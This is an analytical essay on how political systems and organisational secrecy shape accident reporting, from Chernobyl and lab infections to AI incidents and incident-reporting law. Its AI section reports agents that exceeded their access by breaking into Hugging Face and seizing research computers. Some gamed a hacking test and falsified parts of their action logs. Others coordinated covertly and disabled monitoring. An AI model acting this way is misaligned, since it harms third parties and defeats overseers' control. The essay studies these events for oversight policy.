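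The SARS laboratory infections come closest to a controlled comparison. After the 2003 epidemic, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within about eight months. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts one case each in Singapore and Taiwan and four from a single laboratory in China. It dates all six to 2003, though the Beijing infections came to light in 2004. Only the Beijing infections spread to other people, including one researcher's mother, who died. Luck may explain part of this difference, because the Taiwanese researcher had a fever for several days before he went to hospital and could easily have infected his family.

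Pirbright and the American laboratories had problems that censorship did not cause. People at Pirbright had known for years that the drains were in bad condition but could not agree on who should pay to replace them. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, laboratory staff learned in May 2014 that they had contaminated a flu sample with a much more dangerous strain, but the agency's leaders did not hear of it until July. Bad news can move slowly through an organisation even in a country with a free press. Another weakness Pirbright shared with Chernobyl was that the ministry that inspected the site also paid for some of its work.

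### Why counts of accidents mislead

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021, or 14 a year. Eight were fatal. Yet in the United States alone, laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases with the CDC from 2004 to 2010, or 91 a year, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Only 11 of these involved an infection, and none led to a death or further spread.

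The American figure is larger mainly because the law required laboratories to report even releases that harmed nobody. The worldwide study mostly counted events that someone had chosen to publish. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, which attempts its own catalogue, says all earlier lists are incomplete, partly because they rely on self-reporting.

A simple example shows how far this can distort a comparison. Suppose an open country has 100 accidents and records 80 percent of them, while a secretive country has 200 and records 20 percent:

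100 × 0.8 = 80 and 200 × 0.2 = 40.

In this invented example, the open country appears twice as dangerous as the secretive one, although it has half as many accidents. Nobody knows the real recording rates. If a secretive country were safer than its critics assume, incomplete records would hide that too.

Even when an accident is recorded, its cause may remain unknown. The worldwide study attributed 69.3 percent of its incidents to procedural errors by staff, but *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that the cause of many infections is never found. The errors were not necessarily beginners' mistakes. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined nine incidents and found that most of the people infected were highly educated and had years of experience.

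Some of the largest accidents may be missing from the lists. In September 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet weapons plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. In 1977, a flu strain that had disappeared about 20 years earlier returned, first in China and the Soviet Union. Some experts suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, this was probably the most widespread research accident known, but its origin is too uncertain for anyone to list it with confidence.

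Famous cases create the opposite bias. People remember Chernobyl because it was terrible, and concealment helped make it terrible. Anyone who looks only at terrible accidents will therefore find a lot of concealment, even if most accidents in secretive countries end harmlessly.

### Political systems and deaths in disasters

Economists have tried to get around these problems by studying earthquakes, floods and storms. No government causes an earthquake, so differences in death tolls can reflect how well governments prepared and responded. But these studies cannot show whether authoritarian states cause more accidents.

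The best-known study is Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), which covers 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Kahn found that rich countries suffered about as many natural disasters as poor ones but lost far fewer people. He estimated that a country of 100 million people would lose about 944 people a year at an income of $2,000 per person, and 180 at $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

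Later work mostly agrees. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) reviews the literature and reports that democracy and good government reduce vulnerability, while corruption increases it. It also finds that countries with a larger public sector were better at preventing extreme events from doing harm, and that countries that raised more of their revenue from income tax were better at limiting the harm. Collecting income tax requires a state that knows who its residents are and what they earn, so the income tax finding probably reflects competent administration more than any benefit of the tax itself. In *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Costa (2012) asks whether repression matters in addition to income, inequality, corruption and democracy.

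The main difficulty is that most rich countries are democracies. Suppose disasters kill 10 people per million in every rich country and 50 in every poor one, whatever the political system, and that 80 percent of democracies but only 20 percent of autocracies are rich. Then the averages are

democracies: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18

autocracies: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42.

In this example, autocracies seem more than twice as deadly even though the political system has no effect. Researchers therefore compare countries with similar incomes, but this can also mislead. If democracy makes countries richer, holding income constant leaves out part of democracy's benefit.

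Individual disasters show that democracy and low death tolls are only loosely related. In 2010, earthquakes struck Haiti and Chile, which both had elected governments. Chile's was much stronger but killed about 500 people, while Haiti's killed more than 100,000. Cuba, a poor one-party state, evacuates efficiently and usually loses few people to hurricanes. But Myanmar's military government obstructed foreign aid after a 2008 cyclone that killed well over 100,000 people. The most likely explanation for the overall pattern is that voters can punish leaders who let people die, but this helps only if the state can do what voters want.

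The most famous version of this argument is about famine. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, and contrasted independent India with China, which had a famine between 1959 and 1961. But Sen and Jean Drèze also pointed out that ordinary hunger and disease in India killed more people every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had. A free press is much better at drawing attention to a sudden catastrophe than to steady, unspectacular harm.

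COVID-19 deaths were also hard to count. The WHO estimates that at least 20 million people died, nearly three times the roughly seven million deaths that countries reported to it. It attributes the gap to overloaded health systems, a lack of tests and deaths that the pandemic caused indirectly. Early in the pandemic, researchers found that democracies had more recorded deaths per head than other countries, which could mean that they handled the virus worse or that they counted deaths better.

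Political systems do not fully explain under-reporting either. In 2022 the WHO estimated that India, a democracy, had lost about 4.7 million people in the pandemic by the end of 2021, roughly ten times the official count. The Indian government rejected the method. When China abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, it announced about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, while one outside estimate put excess deaths over two months at nearly 1.9 million. The Chinese gap is larger, though the two figures cover different periods and kinds of death. The Indian gap shows that where deaths are poorly registered, they can go uncounted on a similar scale without anyone ordering a cover-up.

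### How often accidents start, how far they spread and what people learn

There is no good evidence that authoritarian governments have more technological accidents. It would not be surprising if they did, because fear discourages people from reporting faults, but the available counts are too small or too dependent on reporting to test this. They certainly cannot show that one country is the most likely source of the next disaster. The cases suggest a more specific danger in organisations that supervise themselves, as the Soviet weapons ministry and the British Atomic Energy Authority did, and TEPCO nearly did. Authoritarian governments probably produce more such organisations, but democracies keep producing them too, especially for military work and for industries they want to promote.

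The evidence is stronger that secrecy makes accidents more harmful once they have begun. At Windscale, officials quickly banned contaminated milk even while their government was preparing to suppress the report, whereas children near Chernobyl drank it. The natural disaster studies also support this claim, though wealth and competent administration seem to matter at least as much as elections. The size of the release or the strength of a containment building can matter more than any of these. If Windscale had released as much iodine as Chernobyl, many children would have become sick despite the milk ban, because some families ignored it.

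Learning from accidents depends less on the political system than Drexel and Kelley's idea of disaster amnesia suggests. The Soviet Union repaired its reactors within a few years, and China tightened its laboratory rules within months of the Beijing infections, but in both cases foreigners already knew about the accident. After Sverdlovsk, which the Soviet government could still deny, outsiders could not tell whether it had changed anything. American companies and regulators had all the information they needed from Davis-Besse but did not use it until a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Published information can also go unnoticed. *Scientific justifications for the political decision-making on environmental remediation* argues that Windscale was perhaps the closest precedent for dealing with contaminated land around Fukushima, yet even technical experts in Japan knew little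 about it. Openness lets outsiders learn from an accident, but someone still needs the job of finding out what happened and the power to make others act on it.

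## AI incidents and oversight in the United States and China

Chernobyl belonged to a Soviet ministry, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology is part of a state academy, but the most capable AI systems of late 2026 belong to private American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China's leading developers are also mostly companies. Alibaba and Tencent are publicly traded, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The Chinese government has much more say over its companies than the American government does, but the term "state programme" does not describe AI development well in either country.

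An AI company can resemble the organisations that supervised themselves at Windscale and Fukushima even if it doesn't answer to a political authority. If nobody outside the company can demand its records, its managers decide what everyone else learns about an accident. An accident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested this in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, without being instructed to, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The two main accounts of the incident are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems.

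The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack computer systems. In each task, a model has to exploit a particular weakness in software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no internet access.

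Some of the tasks were impossible, although the people who designed the test had not intended this. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and many of those with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

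The agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared software service. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

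Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Although the agents had found a shortcut to the correct codes within hours, they expected the program to reject any code obtained by cheating. It made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. METR's explanation is better supported because its investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. However, the records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable".

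A few agents refused to join the attack, but many took part even though they wrote that it went beyond their task. One paused over the harm it might do to another company's systems, then carried on after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI traces some of this to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, complicated forms of cheating became more frequent, and the training process then reinforced them. This looks a little like normalisation of deviance, since breaches that brought no penalty became more common. But at NASA people gradually changed their minds about a risk and could have noticed themselves doing it, whereas here an automatic process changed the model.

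The direct harm was small. The agents gained access to five customers' datasets at Hugging Face. They then gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers, though the company says this did not affect its customers' data or its products. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning an event serious enough to reveal a danger but not a catastrophe.

### Who knew, and when

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account.

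| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet | One team inside OpenAI sees some of this |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity disables the shared service, and staff repair and rebuild it | The leaders of the response know about the outage but not the importance of the messages |
| 11 to 13 July | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
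| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19 to 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents and then to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its involvement | The public |
| August | OpenAI describes the earlier activity, and METR publishes its report | The public |

OpenAI told the public within about a day of tracing the attack to its own agents. Chinese officials stayed silent for six days in January 2020 after privately deciding to prepare for a pandemic. OpenAI said its main failure was not knowing what its agents were doing. Eight weeks passed between its agents' first unauthorised use of the internet and the alert that exposed them.

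The missed warning in May is very similar to the Soviet designers' letter about control rods and the American engineer's memo before Three Mile Island. It shows that information can fail to reach the people who need it even without fear of the security police. One team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages, but the people who dealt with the July outage did not understand what that meant. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

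OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of this incident to improve its monitoring.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI itself claims to have discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, however, its own alert came first and it then notified Hugging Face. The difference matters because only the published account gives OpenAI's monitoring any credit.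 No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold. It restricted internet access, isolated its test environments more strictly and made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. These changes address both the technical flaws and the failure to escalate a warning, but problems continued. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports from the lawsuit that OpenAI said in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

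### What outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs that staff had missed in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own computers. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

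OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes it. It also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

The IAEA's advisers similarly depended on the Soviet delegates' account of Chernobyl in 1986. METR had much better evidence, because OpenAI gave its investigators the agents' own records and supplied more when they noticed gaps and asked. But METR's detailed evidence is about how the agents behaved, while the questions that did most to change the Chernobyl report were about the reactor's design and the people in charge. The public still relies mostly on OpenAI's own account for the equivalent questions about OpenAI.

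The San Francisco news site Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, making the same complaint. He thought the investigators had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

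That may be a responsible reason, since faster progress elsewhere could also be dangerous. But a company protecting its commercial secrets would give the same reason, and readers cannot tell which motive is the real one. The public has the conclusion but little of the evidence, as with the intelligence agencies' views on COVID-19. METR also found that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. Probably no one could have established that without access to internal data, so even a heavily redacted investigation was worth having.

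Both investigations happened because the companies allowed them. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

### Why the law did not require a report

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard for the frameworks. Developers must say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

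New York and Illinois have similar laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested it against the break-in. Three of its four categories require actual harm, the mildest being bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth has several conditions, and an incident must meet them all:

1. The model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
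2. This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.
3. It showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They considered the third the hardest to satisfy. The first was uncertain when they wrote in July, and METR's findings have not made it much clearer. Agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and more than 7 percent of the records METR examined contained false entries, but the false entries METR found were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

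An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and the law did not cover those either.

Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that the law requires a company to report only after it has established that a model was deceptive and that the risk of catastrophe has risen, although the purpose of a report is to help people find that out. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour and serious security failures even when nobody has been harmed. American biological laboratories already follow a similar rule.

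The reports California receives stay largely private. CalMatters (2025) found that the public cannot obtain them through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, but possibly without details that a company calls trade secrets. The state will publish its own summaries from 2027. Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This requirement is useful because the public never had access to OpenAI's most troublesome model. But if a law sets no minimum for these assessments, a company can avoid awkward reports by assessing less. Soviet rules also relied on the RBMK's designers to list the reactor's violations, and they listed none.

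In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but an auditor entitled to see OpenAI's records would at least not have needed OpenAI to choose the dates. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom has since signed a bill creating a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

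### What the lawsuit brought out

Bonta's office did not need an AI law to investigate OpenAI. It subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued on 16 November under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and require the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

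The complaint's most important disclosure is a number. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company had therefore disclosed at most

27 / 80 ≈ 34 percent.

Many of the other incidents may have been trivial, but the public has no list to judge them by. The attorney general says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents and handed over redacted letters and material it had already published. Still, comparing countries by counting the AI accidents that companies announce would be misleading. Someone who relied on announcements from OpenAI, which describes its own response as transparent, would have missed about two thirds of the company's cases.

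OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to its technical reports and new safeguards. He has a point about the rest of the industry, since other companies' published totals may be just as incomplete and no prosecutor has yet obtained theirs.

### Protection for employees who speak up

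A company's employees are best placed to notice an incident it has not reported. SB 53 forbids developers to punish some employees for raising concerns, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintained the shared software service at OpenAI and saw agents leaving messages on it might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but this is of limited use if the dangerous activity is legal.

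The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers to public safety, even if their employer has broken no law. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the demand after the news site Vox revealed it.

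AI workers in the United States can speak much more freely than Soviet reactor engineers could. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development, and some researchers have resigned publicly over safety. However, regulators need reports about particular experiments, and making such a report is much riskier than signing a general letter.

### Chinese rules and the 2023 prediction

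Drexel and Kelley expected the worst AI accidents to come from China, where officials would hide bad news and regulation would serve mainly to keep companies obedient. Some of China's rules fit that description of regulation well. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any generative AI service that could influence opinion. Such services must also uphold "core socialist values".

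But these rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would probably not cover a Chinese research model that behaved like OpenAI's during an internal test. American lawmakers worry much less about political content, but they left a similar gap by defining most reportable incidents in terms of physical harm.

Later Chinese documents address loss of control more directly. A national AI safety framework published in September 2024 warns of systems that might acquire outside resources and copy themselves, and a second version published a year later discusses the danger at greater length. The framework is non-binding guidance. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised through an industry alliance to test their models for dangers and keep dedicated safety teams. There are no published penalties for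 breaking these promises.

China also has a faster reporting rule than California. Since November 2025, operators of computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. As in California, whether an incident must be reported depends largely on the damage it does, such as how many people's data leaked or how much money was lost. If an AI agent escaped from a test and copied a few datasets, the incident might not have to be reported in either place. If it did have to be reported in China, the government would know within hours but would not have to tell anyone else.

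CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, can advise the government but has no known power to inspect a company or stop a training run.

At least one Chinese case does not fit the prediction of secrecy. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from the end of 2025 by researchers connected with Alibaba, reported that an agent in training had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. A security system detected the activity before the researchers did, much as happened later at OpenAI. The researchers could easily have left the incident out of a paper about how to train agents. One voluntary disclosure does not show how many incidents went unmentioned, but Chinese researchers evidently can publish such a report.

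Outsiders can also examine many Chinese models directly. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others often release finished models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own computers. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models and found weak safeguards. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. The testers worked for a rival government, but other people could download the same model and check the results, which no foreigner could have done with an RBMK reactor. Testing a released model does not reveal accidents during training, however, because those happen before there is a finished model to download.

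The public record so far does not support the claim that the danger is greatest in China. The most serious known case of AI agents attacking another organisation on their own came from an American company. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because American models are more capable and so have more opportunity to cause such incidents, and American prosecutors and journalists are better able to expose them. Drexel and Kelley also acknowledged that the leading country would face a high risk of damaging failures.

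### Whether Chinese concern is real

Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the technology brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems. Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, has signed several statements with Western researchers about catastrophic risks and is one of the people behind CnAISDA. The Communist Party also tries to control every powerful organisation in the country, so it has reason to fear a machine it cannot control, even if it does not care about foreigners or open debate.

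On a sceptical reading, much of this is for show. CnAISDA debuted at an international summit in Paris, where the government wanted a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Meanwhile, the state has been pushing for rapid AI adoption across the economy. A plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. The binding rules are strictest about political content, which suggests that officials prioritise controlling it.

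Speeches, frameworks and new associations do not show whether the Chinese government is worried or merely wants to look responsible, because it would produce them in either case. Regulators would give stronger evidence of real concern if they delayed a profitable model because it was hard to control, or punished a company for a reckless experiment that had nothing to do with censorship. They may already have done so in private. Security assessment files and incident reports are not public, and foreigners cannot see which models Chinese companies are testing internally or what officials have told them to stop.

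The two readings are also compatible. Officials could sincerely fear an uncontrollable AI and still conceal an accident, just as Soviet leaders repaired the RBMK reactors but kept lying about the people the explosion had harmed.

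## What governments did after the disasters

Governments have so far had to respond only to small AI accidents. Among people who expect a large one, some think it would finally bring regulation, while others fear a backlash that would stall the technology. Both sides cite Chernobyl, so what governments did after 1986 helps test both predictions.

### What the two predictions claim

Stuart Russell gave the fullest version of the first prediction in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). The unnamed head of an AI company had told him that the companies were in an arms race and none could pull out alone. The executive thought only governments could end the race, by insisting on effective regulation, and he did not expect them to do so without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He is presumably the same man whose "best case" remark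 Russell repeated to NDTV.

This account is second-hand, and the view is convenient for a chief executive because it makes somebody else responsible for his decision to carry on. Russell himself wants governments to decide now what level of risk they will accept for each kind of harm.

The Just Security essay of March 2025 makes the opposite prediction, that a large AI disaster would produce heavy-handed rules and let China overtake the United States. It bases this on what happened to nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but support fell after Three Mile Island, and by 1984 nearly two thirds were opposed. The essay links that accident with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and adds that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it. It proposes modest oversight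 before a disaster happens, including government experts who test advanced models, a central system for reporting incidents, and plans for responding to them.

Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* cites reporting by The Economist that AI company leaders also worry about a catastrophe that would turn the public against AI. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, prefers the example of the Hindenburg, the airship whose destruction in 1937 ended interest in airships.

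Both predictions could come true, because strict rules might stall the technology. But the executive's view needs evidence that Chernobyl led to rules strong enough to restrain competitors, and that a smaller disaster would not have. The essay's view needs evidence that the accidents caused the fall in construction.

### What the nuclear agreements require

Governments moved quickly at first, adopting two conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2006), the accident had a "decisive influence" on international nuclear law.

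| Agreement | In force or founded | What members undertake | How others can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification | October 1986 | To report the time, place and nature of an accident if radiation could cross a border in amounts that matter for safety | No inspections or fines |
| Convention on Assistance | February 1987 | To list the experts and equipment they could offer in an emergency | Each country decides whether to help |
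| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | May 1989 | To share experience and let experts from other plants review their own | Pressure from other operators; no power to close a plant |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | October 1996 | To maintain safety laws, a regulator and emergency plans, and to report on them regularly | Other members question the reports |

The notification convention addresses the Soviet silence of April 1986. A government must tell affected countries about an accident, either itself or through the IAEA, and must also tell the IAEA, as the agency explains in *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the convention lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

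The convention's weakness is that the country where an accident happens decides whether there is anything to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

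The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* requires even less, because it lets a country that receives a request decide whether it can help and on what terms.

WANO is an association of companies and other plant operators, with no direct link to governments. Its founders met in Moscow in May 1989. According to WANO, operators could no longer believe after Chernobyl that it was enough to look after safety within their own companies or countries. WANO carried out its first review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. The IAEA says WANO's long-term goal is to review every reactor at least once every six years.

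These reviews depend on confidentiality. In *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, WANO's chairman, José Gago, told World Nuclear News that it creates the openness members need to help one another. An engineer may well admit more to a colleague from another plant than to a journalist, but confidentiality also prevents the public from knowing whether a plant acted on the advice. Every operator belongs to WANO, yet membership did not make TEPCO build a higher sea wall at Fukushima. After the accident, WANO set up a commission to strengthen its own work.

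Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, after about two years of expert meetings. It is the only one of the four agreements that commits governments to regulate their power stations, and it covers civil plants on land but not military reactors. Members submit national reports, answer written questions and discuss the reports at review meetings, normally every three years. The IAEA calls this process "non-coercive" in *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, and the NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, notes that the convention has no provisions for verification.

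The IAEA maintains that the process has made nuclear power safer, because members assess themselves, question one another and share good practice. But these activities at and around the meetings do not measure safety at the plants. Japan, for example, had joined the convention, which requires governments to separate their regulator effectively from anyone who promotes nuclear power. Yet its regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted the industry when the reactors at Fukushima melted down, twelve years after the first review meeting. Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment on reactor design, but in 2015 the members settled for a declaration that is not legally binding.

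Chernobyl did lead to international rules, but not the kind the AI executive hopes for, because none of these agreements lets anyone stop a country from running a dangerous reactor. The Soviet Union restarted Chernobyl's Unit 1 in October 1986, and the plant kept producing electricity until 2000. Hinderstein (2026) notes in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* that seven RBMK reactors still operate in Russia. They are safer now mainly because Soviet engineers fixed flaws in the design.

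Three Mile Island is evidence against the claim that only a huge disaster leads to safety reforms. The accident killed nobody in the short term, but the American regulator responded with binding requirements, including permanent inspectors at the plants. By the end of 1979, American nuclear companies had also founded an institute to review one another's reactors, ten years before WANO was founded.

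Governments can also weaken the rules made after a disaster. Hinderstein argues that the Trump administration is now undoing American nuclear regulation that earlier administrations strengthened after Chernobyl, the attacks of September 2001 and Fukushima.

### Whether the accidents stopped reactor construction

The Just Security essay cites only "statistical analysis" as the source of its two percentages. They most likely come from the work of the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. For *Splitting Atoms* (2011), he assembled data on reactor construction in 123 countries from 1965 to 2000 and concluded that major accidents make a country substantially less likely to build reactors, especially if it is a democracy or has no nuclear industry yet.

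If the figures do come from this research, the one for Three Mile Island has changed its meaning on the way. Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a country builds. Suppose an accident lowers that probability from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. It has fallen by

(10 − 2.8) / 10 = 72 percent.

The number of reactors built could fall by much less than 72 percent, for example if the countries that give up would have built one reactor each and the countries that continue build ten each. Fuhrmann warned in *Nuclear Inertia* (2011), an article for Slate, that it might be premature to expect Fukushima to curtail nuclear power substantially.

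A simple count gives a smaller decline. The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built?* (2016) reported that 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before Chernobyl and 194 in the three decades after it:

409 / 32 ≈ 12.8 a year, and 194 / 30 ≈ 6.5 a year.

That is a fall of about half. Decisions to build reactors probably fell by more, because many reactors that opened in the late 1980s were already under construction in 1986. But the figures don't show what caused the fall.

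Nuclear power's decline also had other causes, some of which came before the accidents. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, reports that the number of reactors started worldwide dropped significantly from 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. Demand for large power stations had grown by 6 to 7 percent a year in the 1960s, but began to shrink after the 1973 oil crisis. High interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years. *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Koomey, 2013) reports that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before that accident.

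Csereklyei tested the accidents' effects on reactor construction with data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island. Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, though in some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Energy consumption and whether a country was already building reactors also affected construction. Interest rates and inflation had no significant effect, so her results give less support to the usual financial explanation.

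*Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) goes further and gives accidents only a minor role. It examines when 79 countries connected their first sizable commercial reactor. Countries did so mostly when they had a large economy, fast-growing demand for electricity and good relations with a supplier such as the United States or the Soviet Union. By the early 1990s, few countries without reactors met these conditions. These results are hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's finding that accidents deterred newcomers most. But they do not show what happened in countries that already had nuclear power, where most new reactors would have been built.

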